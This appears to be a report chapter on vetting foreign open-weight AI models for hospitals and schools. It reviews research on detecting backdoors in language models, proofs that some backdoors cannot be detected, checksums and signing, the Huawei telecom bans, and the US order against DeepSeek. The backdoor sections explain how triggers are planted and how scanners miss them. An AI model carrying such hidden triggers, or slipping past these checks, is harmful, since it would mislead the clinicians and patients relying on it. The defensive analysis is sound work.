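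*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches to detecting backdoors. The first looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models, but a backdoor's effect on the weights of a large model is too slight to stand out. The second, trigger inversion, runs the model and searches for an input that sets off strange behaviour. It did better as models grew, but needs far more computing.

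The programme did not solve the problem for language models, where the trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as well as a fixed phrase. Reese and colleagues call these models "a security crisis" and say that the number of possible inputs makes traditional detection infeasible. A detector's alarm also does not prove sabotage. Reese and colleagues found that ordinary training can produce similar weaknesses by accident, as when an image model learns to associate cows with grass.

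In February 2026, Microsoft published a more practical scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). It relies on the paper's observation that models with a planted backdoor tend to memorise the examples used to plant it. The scanner gives a model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and has it generate text from there, under 510 different settings for how it picks each token. The resulting text often includes some of the poisoned examples, including the trigger.

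The scanner then extracts recurring phrases and places each one before ordinary questions. It scores the phrases on three signs of a trigger: the model gives the phrase little attention while processing the rest of the prompt, its answers become more predictable, and they differ sharply from its usual ones. Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten highest-scoring phrases changes the model's behaviour.

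The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but by the arithmetic above, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. In most of the missed cases the team examined, the scanner either did not pick out the trigger from the leaked text or ranked it too low.

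If a scanner catches 88% of backdoors, a clean result would lower the estimated chance of a backdoor from 5% to about 0.6%. But that assumes a real attacker's backdoor would be as easy to find as Microsoft's test cases. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, about half the size of Qwen3.8-27B. All the test backdoors were added by fine-tuning and had fixed triggers, so the results may not carry over to the backdoors that Hu's team planted through web text at the start of training.

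The last step of the scan also looks only for fixed answers or insecure code. A summariser that dropped drug allergies would give a different, plausible summary for every patient, so catching it would require a new test. Microsoft's post *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one part of a broader defence, and notes that the scanner needs the model files, so customers of a closed service cannot use it.

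### Reading the model's internal activity

An auditor can also train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise the activations that go with a backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, reports an experiment in which planted triggers made models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. Features of the models' internal activity separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. However, a hospital would not know the triggers in advance, as the researchers did.

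Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tried to do without that knowledge in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026). They took a public model that they assumed was clean and trained it to copy a suspect model's activations on roughly ten thousand ordinary prompts. The copy learned how the suspect normally behaves, but not how it responds to a trigger, because no trigger appeared in the training prompts. They then ran both models on 518 groups of new prompts and looked for the groups where the two differed most.

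One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter did not trigger the quotes, but the two models being compared still differed unusually on them, which would have shown an auditor where to look. Another model adopted a romantic tone when users said they were in acute emotional distress, a backdoor that would be particularly dangerous in a school's AI tutor. The method flagged all eight backdoored models. The researchers also ran Microsoft's leakage test on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of memorised examples, so an auditor would benefit from using both methods.

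These results also warrant caution. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the team deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. An arbitrary trigger, such as a random string of characters, has no related topics that could reveal it. Trying to hide the Harry Potter backdoor from the detector made the backdoor unreliable, but the team tried this on only one model.

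Researchers already know that Chinese models censor some topics, so censorship can be used to check whether the detector works. It gave a modest signal for politically sensitive Chinese topics on Qwen2.5. On an older 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, none of the relevant groups ranked among the ten most suspicious. An auditor who relied on the detector alone could easily have missed that model's political training. Asking it a few questions about Tiananmen would take less work and be more informative. Haselhorst and colleagues say that a clean result does not prove a model is safe.

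### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

Better scanners may not be enough, because some backdoors are undetectable in a mathematical sense. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two results, and the difference between them matters to a hospital that has the weights.

The first kind of backdoor can be hidden in any model that an auditor can only query. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. A customer who buys the code from the company uses it to change a few minor digits in the application, and the model approves the loan. The bank cannot find an input that triggers the backdoor unless it can forge a signature, which would mean breaking the cryptography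 that protects online banking. This backdoor can also survive further training.

That guarantee does not hold against an auditor who has the weights and can look for the hidden check. The second result holds even against an auditor who has both the weights and the training data, but only for certain simple models, such as a network with a single hidden layer between its input and output. The trainer follows the normal procedure but secretly chooses the "random" starting numbers so that they contain a pattern. The proof assumes that no computer can solve certain mathematical problems in a reasonable time, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

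*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the idea to networks with many layers. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell weights with this backdoor from weights without one. The network has to meet strict conditions. Its first layer must be a random table of numbers that training never changes, and in the later layers small changes must stay small and large ones must stay large. The backdoor lets the trainer find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same, which is narrower than what a spy might want.

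Ordinary language models do not meet these conditions. Bogdanov and colleagues describe another construction that covers some language models, but it relies on a way of scrambling programs that is far too slow to use, and even a model without a backdoor would have to contain scrambled code. So the theorems do not show that Qwen or Llama could contain a perfectly hidden backdoor today. They do rule out a test that works on every possible network, so a supplier that claims to have one is wrong.

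*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) reports a more encouraging result about outsiders who can only poison training data. Under this kind of attack, the model has to learn its trigger from examples. A defender with the weights and the same number of examples can therefore learn the trigger rule by repeating the training. An attacker cannot use poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard for the model to learn. Tests on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this.

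But the defender needs examples of the trigger at work, and a hospital would probably have none until after an attack. Kaneko also excludes attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the randomness of training. A developer can do both, unlike an outsider who posts comments on websites.

### Checksums, signatures and bills of materials

Showing that nobody has altered a file is much easier than showing that the model in it is safe. A checksum is a short code calculated from every bit of a file. With SHA-256, the usual method, changing a single weight gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same code. If a hospital's checksum matches the developer's, the hospital has the developer's file.

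The developer's checksum has to come from a trustworthy source, because a lookalike page can list a checksum that matches its own poisoned copy. In model signing, the publisher signs the checksums with a private key so that anyone can verify who published the files. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a standard tool for signing models in April 2025. A valid signature from Alibaba would prove that the files came from Alibaba, but it would not rule out a backdoor that Alibaba had planted itself.

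A compressed copy has a different checksum from the original, even if it was made honestly. A hospital that needs a smaller version can avoid relying on a stranger's copy by downloading the official weights, checking them, and compressing them itself or through its contractor. It should then record the compressed file's checksum and run its tests on that file.

An AI bill of materials is a list of what went into a model or product, such as the base model, datasets, software and licences. Two widely used formats for listing software components, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI models. A hospital could learn from the list that the supplier of a note-taking tool built it on Qwen, and who adapted the model. But the supplier fills in the list and can only include what it knows, so a signature on the list shows who wrote it but doesn't prove that it is complete. For an open-weight model,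 the training data entry may be little more than "public web text".

### What a hospital can check and what needs a national laboratory

| Check | Who could run it | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Compare checksums and verify signatures | A hospital or school district's IT staff | The files are the ones the publisher released |
| Try the model on a few thousand real tasks, including with later dates | The same staff, with clinicians or teachers to judge the answers | A limit on the failure rate for that kind of work |
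| Scan for backdoors or compare activations | A specialist contractor or university group | The model lacks some known kinds of backdoor |
| Develop new detectors, test them on planted backdoors and examine the largest models | A national laboratory or security institute | How far to trust the scans, and whether a particular model raises concerns |

Most hospital trusts and school districts could carry out the first two checks. A small district may struggle to find enough teachers to review thousands of answers, but it could share the work with neighbouring districts. A larger trust could pay for the activation test. Haselhorst and colleagues have published their code, and each audit uses about as much computing as a short round of fine-tuning. An expert would need to interpret the result, because the method produces a ranking of suspicious topics rather than a verdict.

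Testing the detectors themselves takes much more work. TrojAI's testing teams came from NIST, Sandia National Laboratories and two university research centres, and they had to build large collections of backdoored models before they could measure how well any detector worked. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated team or certification body to test AI before using it in critical systems. This would be unrealistic for a single hospital, but a national health service could do it.

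Open weights make it easier for hospitals to share an audit. If a national laboratory examines one release of Qwen and publishes the checksum with its findings, every hospital can confirm in minutes that it has the same file. Britain tried something similar with telecom equipment when it oversaw a centre that Huawei opened and funded to review the company's code. Each hospital would still have to test the model with its own letters and tools, and the laboratory would have to repeat its audit for the next version.

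If a scan finds a backdoor, the hospital should stop using the model rather than try to repair it. TrojAI's teams could weaken backdoors but could not be sure of removing them, and Zingg and colleagues conclude that only retraining from scratch would be certain to remove such a flaw.

Auditors can answer some questions only with access to the company that made the model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors examine developers' training processes and internal records and interview their staff. They describe four levels of assurance, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, even with a cooperative developer. They want governments to require such audits when buying AI, with particularly strong requirements in health. A hospital trust is unlikely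 to get such access to Alibaba or OpenAI by itself, but a government buying for a whole country might.

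## What do the decisions on Huawei and other telecom vendors teach?

Governments excluded Huawei from their phone networks without publicly proving that it had spied on anyone. They reasoned that China could direct the company, that Huawei's equipment would give China something useful, and that nobody could inspect or contain the equipment well enough. The first argument applies about as well to Alibaba or DeepSeek. The argument about containment is much weaker for a model that summarises letters on an isolated server, though it gets stronger with every tool a hospital connects.

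### Australia's test for vendors

In August 2018 Australia became the first country to keep Huawei out of its 5G networks. In *Government Provides 5G Security Guidance to Australian Carriers*, the ministers responsible, Morrison and Fifield (2018), warned phone companies against vendors that would probably have to follow another government's "extrajudicial directions" (orders that do not come from a court), even where these broke Australian law. The ministers named no company or country, but Huawei announced that the government had banned it and ZTE, another Chinese equipment maker (Engadget, 2018).

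The government's reasoning depended on how 5G works. Older mobile networks have a core and an edge. The core checks who customers are, routes their calls and bills them, while the edge consists mostly of radios. An operator could buy radios from a vendor it distrusted and keep that vendor out of the core. In 5G, sensitive functions gradually move towards the edge, so this separation breaks down. The government said it had found no combination of technical controls that dealt with the risk well enough.

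The Australian government relied on a 2017 law that took effect in September 2018. The law required carriers to protect their networks from interference and tell the government about risky changes, and it let ministers intervene. In its announcement, the government explained how carriers should interpret these duties. The announcement included no cost estimate, but in January 2019 the telecom company TPG cancelled a new mobile network designed around Huawei equipment after spending about A$100 million on it.

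Australia has kept the policy. The Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre's *5G Security Guidance* (2025) tells operators to check whether a vendor is selling someone else's technology under its own name. A note-taking tool built on an unnamed base model raises the same problem. The guidance also says that some exposure to foreign direction may be unavoidable, and that operators should be able to cut off a contractor's access themselves.

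The guidance has no list of countries, so an operator must ask an American vendor the same question. ECIPE's *5G and National Security*, from a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, observed that this kind of screening judges a foreign government's power over a vendor more than the vendor itself, and compared the situation to the distrust of American online services after the 2013 revelations about the US National Security Agency.

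### Britain inspects Huawei's code

Britain tried inspecting Huawei's products before excluding them. In 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, where security-cleared staff examined the products Huawei sold to British operators. Huawei indirectly owned the centre, so from 2014 an oversight board led by British officials reported each year on the centre's work.

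The Huawei oversight board's confidence fell as the inspectors learned more. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* concluded that the centre had provided assurance that risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later, in its report on 2017–18, the board could offer "only limited assurance". In 2019 it described further serious faults in Huawei's engineering but did not blame the Chinese state for them, as Li and Soo reported in the South China Morning Post. One product contained 70 full copies of four different versions of the same encryption library. The centre also struggled to confirm that the code it had read was the code running in British networks.

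A decade of skilled inspection showed that Huawei's code was bad but could not establish that the equipment was safe. Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report* notes that by the 2020 report the centre's abilities had improved, and that auditors from Ernst & Young had no major concern about its independence from Huawei's headquarters. That year's report also discussed a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use, according to Converge Digest, and the board had seen nothing to make it confident that Huawei could fix the underlying problems.

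The British government did not ban Huawei on those findings. In January 2020 it allowed the company to supply up to 35% of the edge of 5G networks and none of the core. In May the United States tightened its sanctions, which cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. Huawei would have to redesign its products around other chips, and the National Cyber Security Centre concluded that it could no longer vouch for the products. In July the government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and to remove it from their networks by the end of 2027. It estimated that its decisions that year would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

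The legal power came later, in the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, which lets ministers designate a vendor on national security grounds and direct operators to limit or remove its equipment. Operators that don't comply can be fined up to 10% of turnover. In October 2022 ministers used this power to give 35 operators binding instructions about Huawei.

A decision in Washington had therefore changed Britain's policy within six months, and something similar could happen with AI. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the US administration was considering trade restrictions on Moonshot and an order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. A British hospital that rents Kimi from an American cloud company could lose it at short notice, though a hospital with its own copy could keep running it.

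### American purchasing bans reach schools and clinics

The United States first restricted the government's own purchases. Section 889 of the defence budget law for 2019 bars federal agencies from buying certain telecom and video equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies. Since August 2020 it has also barred agencies from contracting with companies that rely on this equipment, even for work unrelated to the contract. Universities and hospitals cannot spend federal grants on the equipment, so the ban also affects institutions that sell nothing to the government.

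The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) publishes a second list, the Covered List, of equipment and services it considers a national security risk. Nobody may buy listed equipment with money from the FCC's subsidy fund, which helps pay for internet connections in schools, libraries and rural clinics. Since late 2022 the FCC has also refused to authorise new telecom equipment from Huawei and ZTE for sale.

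Removing equipment already in use has been slow and expensive. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to replace Chinese equipment, mainly in small rural networks, but the approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, according to Sharma. So for years the programme could pay less than 40 cents of each approved dollar. Congress eventually provided another $3 billion, and the work was still unfinished in September 2026.

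An executive order from May 2019 (Federal Register, 2019) covers more than telecom equipment. It lets the Commerce Department block transactions in technology from companies under a foreign adversary's ownership, control or jurisdiction if the transactions pose an undue risk. Its definition of technology includes software, so it could plausibly cover a model. The department can also approve a transaction on condition that the parties reduce the risk.

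In 2024 the department used this power to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. An antivirus program can read almost every file on a computer and receives constant updates from its maker. It is therefore closer to Huawei's equipment than to a downloaded model, even though the program and the model are both software.

### Europe's toolbox and the law that may replace it

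The EU's 5G toolbox of January 2020 recommended that member states assess how far a foreign government could influence each supplier, and keep high-risk vendors out of the most sensitive parts of their networks. Each government decided whether to act. Sweden banned Huawei and ZTE in October 2020, but by June 2023 only ten of the 27 member states had used their powers to restrict high-risk vendors. In July 2024 Germany agreed deadlines with its operators for such restrictions, the last at the end of 2029. In 2025 Spain's interior ministry was still using Huawei equipment to store court-ordered wiretaps.

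The European Commission now wants binding rules. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published on 20 January, would revise the EU's Cybersecurity Act to target "non-technical risks". DLA Piper's *EU Commission looks to strengthen EU cybersecurity resilience and capabilities* (2026) describes these as the chance that a foreign state's influence over a supplier disrupts a service or compromises a product. Mobile operators would have to remove high-risk suppliers' components from key parts of their networks within 36 months of the Commission listing those suppliers. The Commission estimates that this would cost operators €3.4 to 4.3 billion a year for five years.

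The proposal is not yet law, and its rules on suppliers are the most disputed part. By May, several member states had asked the Council's lawyers whether it has the right legal basis, according to the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2026). In September, El Español's *El Parlamento Europeo reduce a dos años el plazo* (2026) reported that the European Parliament wanted to shorten the deadline to two years, while Spain wanted four. The chief executives of 17 European operators warned that removing equipment could use up the money for building 5G and 6G, according to *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily.

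At the end of November, the member states reportedly dropped one of the proposal's main elements, a power to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks. They feared economic retaliation from Beijing, according to *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026), which relies on reporting by Politico. The EU would still be able to ban individual companies, and Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) notes that Huawei remains exposed.

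The proposal applies to health bodies only indirectly, by covering the types of organisation listed in NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive. That list includes hospitals and other healthcare providers but not schools or universities, although an education ministry could be covered as part of central government.

The text itself provides for the removal of telecom equipment, but before banning a supplier from hospitals, the Commission would have to assess the risks, identify the "key ICT assets" in healthcare, consider whether hospitals had alternatives, and adopt a separate legal act. It would also have to decide whether a file that a hospital downloaded for free counts as a component from that supplier. A hospital that broke such a ban could be fined up to 7% of its worldwide turnover.

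The Commission could also choose milder measures for hospitals. The proposal lists bans on sending data to other countries, network separation, disabling remote access, and independent testing. A hospital that runs a model on its own server and blocks outgoing connections has already taken several of these measures.

### Four premises

The case for excluding a vendor that nobody has caught doing anything wrong rests on four premises:

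1. A rival state can compel the firm to help it.
2. The state has a motive to do so.
3. Interfering with the product would give the state a useful capability.
4. Buyers could not detect or contain the interference in time.

If all four premises hold, waiting for proof is a mistake, because proof would come only when the damage happens. If any premise fails, so does the argument, though a buyer might still reject the product for ordinary reasons such as poor quality. How well the premises hold for AI depends on practical differences between AI models and telecom equipment.

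| | Huawei 5G equipment | Self-hosted model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's access after delivery | Often continues, for maintenance and support | None, unless the buyer grants it |
| Changes to the product | Regular software updates from the vendor | None until the buyer installs another version |
| Supply | The vendor makes every unit | Anyone with the file can copy it |
| Inspection | Experts can read the source code if the vendor shares it | Anyone can test the file, but nobody can read it as rules |
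| Replacement | Years of work on masts and exchanges | A new file, followed by new tests |

**Compulsion** works much the same way for telecom vendors and AI developers. Lawyers disagree about China's intelligence law, but their disagreement applies equally to Huawei and Alibaba, and a buyer should assume that either company would comply. A less well-known Chinese rule may matter more in practice. Since September 2021, it has required makers of network products to report security flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. The Commission's proposal treats such laws as a sign that a country poses a risk, because the state can learn of a flaw before customers can fix it. If a Chinese developer reported a prompt that reliably hijacked its model, officials might know about it before the hospitals running that model did.

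The **motive** for spying on phone networks is clear. In 2024 American officials said that hackers working for China had broken into several large US phone companies and reached some of the systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. The hackers used stolen passwords and known flaws in Western equipment, which shows that a ban on Huawei does little to protect a badly maintained network. Spies also want medical records, as the theft from the insurer Anthem suggests. An intelligence service has a less obvious reason to sabotage a mathematics tutor. A propaganda department might want to influence a history tutor, but it would not need a secret order, because Chinese rules already make developers censor their models.

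States have used vendors in this way. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. They rigged many of the machines so that they could read the messages. The company stayed in business until 2018, although some customers had suspected it for years. The risk of exposure probably discourages Alibaba from planting a backdoor, but it did not stop two democracies from doing so.

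The comparison with telecom vendors starts to weaken on whether the vendor gains **a useful capability**. A phone network carries the calls and locations of millions of people, and a vendor that maintains it might be able to copy that traffic or shut the network down in a war. A model that summarises letters holds no records of its own and cannot send anything out. A backdoor could still make it omit drug allergies after a certain date, in every hospital that used the same file. Such sabotage would be cruel, but hard to aim and of little use for collecting intelligence.

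A backdoor would be harder to detect in model weights than in Huawei's equipment, but much easier to contain. The staff in Banbury could read Huawei's source code and still gave only limited assurance, whereas no available test can rule out a backdoor in a large model. But a base station has to communicate with the outside world and needs regular servicing, while a summariser needs no outside connection. A hospital can therefore contain most of what a hostile developer could do by blocking outgoing connections and having doctors check the summaries, even if it never finds the backdoor.

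That answer changes if the same model runs an agent that handles email, because the hospital cannot simply cut it off. Australia's reasoning about 5G then fits quite well, because a hospital may approve a Chinese model for a harmless task at the edge of its work and later connect it to the records system, the inbox and the appointment book without deciding to trust it with the core.

### Updates, dependence and hidden parts

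The most serious public allegation about Huawei's equipment is that a software update from the company, installed in an Australian phone network in 2012, contained malicious code that copied data to China and then deleted itself. Bloomberg reported this in December 2021, citing former security officials, and Huawei denied it. According to Sharma, no one has publicly confirmed any case in which a state used a Huawei backdoor for espionage.

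A hospital chooses when to update a downloaded model, but each time it replaces Qwen with a newer version, it has to trust Alibaba again. It can, however, test the new version for as long as it likes while the old one keeps working, which phone companies often could not do.

Sharma argues that Huawei's power came from its customers' dependence rather than from secret access. Customers had to keep returning to the company because their networks were built around its equipment, and institutions that rely on the next release of a Chinese model could become dependent in the same way. Beijing is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of its most advanced models. If it imposed them, a hospital would keep the version it had, but that version would fall behind newer models.

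Sharma acknowledges that the dependence is shallow for now. A hospital can switch models far more easily than a phone company can replace its masts, but switching still takes work. If five tools use the same model and a clinician needs 150 hours to check 3,000 summaries for each, testing the replacement would take 750 hours, or about 20 weeks of one person's full-time work. The hospital would also have to repeat any fine-tuning and rewrite prompts that staff had adjusted to the old model. This work grows with every tool, so it helps to keep prompts, test letters and training examples in a form that works with any model.

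Hidden parts are a problem with both telecom equipment and AI models. Section 889 required contractors to find out whether a camera sold under an unfamiliar brand contained parts from a listed company. A hospital has to do the same for derivative models, which are easier to disguise because the supplier can rename a file in seconds.

An open-weight model can raise the same problem as telecom equipment when it is sold with hardware. In 2025 Malaysia announced a national AI system consisting of DeepSeek running on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. A hospital that bought a ready-made server of this kind would also be buying physical equipment from a vendor that services it, so the telecom precedents would apply almost directly to the server, whatever the hospital thought of the model.

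### Should the precedent carry over?

The best argument for extending the telecom exclusions to foreign AI models is that excluding a vendor is cheap before anyone depends on it and very expensive afterwards, as the rural American networks found. Britain let Huawei in, spent ten years inspecting its products and then paid to remove them. Hospitals are still choosing their first AI models, so a rule adopted now would require little replacement. Britain's experience also suggests that more testing may never produce enough confidence, particularly in AI models, which are harder to inspect than Huawei's code. If hospitals will want AI agents within a few years, judging a model by today's harmless uses repeats the mistake of judging 5G by the design of older networks.

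The best argument against applying the telecom precedent to open-weight models is that the bans addressed a problem that self-hosting largely removes. Governments acted because vendors kept some access to their equipment and operators could not shut them out. A fixed model file on an isolated server gives the developer no such access. A ban on weights also does less good, because it cannot recall the copies people already have. Sharma points out that the restrictions Congress has enacted on Chinese models, such as the order to remove DeepSeek from Pentagon systems, all work through the government's own purchasing. Sharma also doubts that a general ban on downloads would be lawful.

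The argument about timing is weaker for AI models because it relies on the high cost of replacing masts. If a hospital can change models in a few months, it can wait for better evidence. The argument against exclusion also has a gap, since it depends on the hospital keeping the server sealed. The precedents support keeping patient data off services hosted by Chinese developers, where the company has continuing access and the buyer has no control. They also support great caution about agents that can send data out. They give much less support to banning a self-hosted summariser simply because of where its developer is based.

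### Was exclusion really trade policy?

China has long argued that security was a pretext. At a World Trade Organization meeting in June 2026, it called the EU's planned supplier rules discriminatory, according to Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026). In July, Xinhua's *Chinese business community says proposed EU rules go beyond security needs* (2026) reported a similar complaint from China's trade promotion council. Both are Chinese state outlets, but American conduct gave the charge some substance, because a government would not normally offer to bargain over a company it sincerely considered an intolerable danger. In 2018 President Trump eased penalties that had nearly destroyed ZTE, partly as a favour to Xi Jinping during trade talks, and in 2019 he said that a trade deal might include Huawei.

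The charge of protectionism fits some countries badly. Australia had no large maker of mobile network equipment to protect, and China was its biggest export market. Europe had two, Ericsson and Nokia, but Ericsson's chief executive opposed Sweden's ban on Huawei, and the company's sales in China fell sharply after the ban. Trade interests can also weaken security rules, as the EU's retreat from designating countries shows.

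The commercial motive is more obvious in AI than it was in telecoms. The United States never had a strong rival to Huawei in 5G radios, but its companies sell the leading closed AI models, and cheap Chinese open-weight models threaten their prices. American industry is divided, however. Sharma reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. A commercial motive does not make a security warning false, but it is a good reason for a hospital to check which of the four premises the warning rests on and whether that premise holds for its planned use of the model.

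## Which public bodies are already barred from using these models?

Hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs must remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, because a federal order issued in summer 2026 binds every civilian agency. Several American states, Australia, Taiwan and South Korea also restrict DeepSeek in government. Most other hospitals, universities and school districts fall outside these rules. Few of the rules make clear whether they cover weights that a buyer downloads and runs without connecting to the company.

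### The American order against DeepSeek

The US government published the order on 20 October 2026 in the Federal Register, its official journal, as document 2026-21447. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, had issued it under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The act grew out of a 2017 directive that required agencies to stop using Kaspersky's antivirus software, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. The act set up a council of officials from several agencies, which can consider warnings from inside or outside government about a supplier, review public and non-public evidence, and recommend action.

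The council can only recommend orders. According to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issues them for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. An exclusion order stops purchases, while a removal order makes agencies take out what they already have. The first announced order of either kind came in September 2025, when the intelligence director acted against Acronis, a Swiss security company, as National Law Review reports. The DeepSeek order requires both exclusion and removal.

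Reports give different dates for Mullin's order. Johnson's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) dates Mullin's letter to 26 June. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) says the signed order in the notice's appendix gives an original release date of 24 July. EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026) mentions both dates and reports finding no official explanation for the difference. The July date is safer to use because it appears on the order itself.

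Agencies had only 60 days from the order's issuance to request an exception. Counting from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order became public. The order's wording, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, does not match Johnson's statement that agencies must apply 60 days in advance. A software company with a DeepSeek model in its product may have first heard of the order in October, after its federal customers had lost the chance to request an exception.

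An agency that applied in time had to give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a mission-critical function, and describe other ways of reducing the risk. CISA, the cybersecurity agency within DHS, decides on these requests. It is not public whether any agency applied. The Secretary must review the order within a year and annually after that.

The order applies to civilian agencies of the federal executive branch, except for their national security systems. It covers veterans' hospitals, Indian Health Service hospitals, and schools run directly by the Interior Department's Bureau of Indian Education. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that the order does not stop private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek. State universities and ordinary school districts are not federal agencies, so the order does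 not apply to their own systems.

### Reasons that mostly concern data sent to China

DHS's main concern is where users' data goes. According to Bot Mutiny, the department says DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives intelligence agencies broad access to private companies' systems. It also says DeepSeek collects personal information when people open accounts and may track their devices, and that government staff could send sensitive data to China in their prompts. The department cites research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

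None of this applies to a veterans' hospital that runs the weights on a server with no outside connection. The only DHS reason that does apply is that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The order does not report a confirmed breach. Protect AI's clean scan of the official R1 weights is evidence against malware, but CAISI's hijacking tests support the claim of other vulnerabilities.

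Johnson notes that some of the department's concerns could apply equally to American models, since they also collect personal data and receive whatever users type. DeepSeek differs from those models in its exposure to Chinese law, which Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai share. But the order names only DeepSeek, so it does not prevent a veterans' hospital from switching to Alibaba's Qwen, which would do little to reduce the risk that DHS describes.

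Some other American measures against Chinese developers do not ban the use of their models. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI issued an advisory accusing DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models to train their own. The DeepSeek order does not cite that advisory. Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which limits the American technology it can obtain but does not make it illegal for a hospital to use its GLM models.

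### Does the order cover a downloaded copy?

The order almost certainly covers official DeepSeek weights on a veterans' hospital's own server. It applies to information technology products that DeepSeek developed, which plainly include a model DeepSeek trained. A free download may not count as a purchase, but the duty to remove products from agency systems applies whether or not anyone paid for them. Isolating the server does not exempt the hospital, though it could have offered the isolation as a mitigation when it applied for an exception.

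The order also requires agencies to remove "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", but does not define the phrase. It seems to cover both a copy of R1 hosted by an American cloud company and a note-taking tool built on a fine-tuned DeepSeek model. In both cases the third party supplies DeepSeek's weights, even if no data goes to China.

It is less clear whether the order applies to products that contain none of those weights. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, ask whether it covers models trained on DeepSeek's outputs. Their example is the Nemotron family of models, which the American chip company Nvidia has trained with heavy reliance on DeepSeek models. If "developed using" includes training data, a veterans' hospital might have to remove an American company's model.

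Software is another difficult case, because programmers usually use "implementation" to mean working code. In October DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the program it uses to run its models efficiently, and Brand and Lambert expect other companies to adopt it quickly. A cloud company could run Llama with some of DeepSeek's code and so offer a service developed using a DeepSeek implementation, even though no DeepSeek model is involved. Taken literally, the phrase might even cover an appointment system whose programmers had asked DeepSeek for help with a few lines of code.

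DHS probably did not intend to go that far. A sensible reading would cover only products that contain DeepSeek's weights, including altered versions, or that send requests to its service. But DHS has not endorsed that reading, so a supplier cannot rely on it. A hospital buying for a federal agency should get written answers on the base model, the models used to produce training data, and the serving software, then ask its contracting officer about anything that involves DeepSeek.

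### When a private hospital has a federal contract

FASCSA orders can also bind private companies through a standard clause that agencies have had to include in new contracts since December 2023. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* explains that a contractor may not supply a prohibited product to the government or use one in performing the contract. Contractors must also check SAM.gov, the government's contracting database, for new orders during the contract. According to DHS, the prohibition is at section 40.202(e) of the rewritten federal purchasing rules, so newer contracts may cite that section.

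A private hospital in Ohio that scans veterans under a federal contract would have to stop using a DeepSeek-based tool to draft their radiology reports, because it would be using the tool to perform the contract. It could keep using the tool for its other patients. Shared systems, such as a scheduling program that books both groups, are harder to judge because what counts as use under the clause is open to dispute.

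FASCSA is narrower in this respect than the telecom ban in Section 889, which can disqualify a contractor for using Huawei equipment in unrelated work. A hospital may still decide to remove the tool everywhere, since keeping two systems and training staff to use the right one would be expensive and easy to get wrong.

Many American hospitals will not have this problem. Accepting patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, does not generally make a hospital a federal contractor under these purchasing rules. Federal research grants alone do not generally make a university one either, although grants can come with their own conditions.

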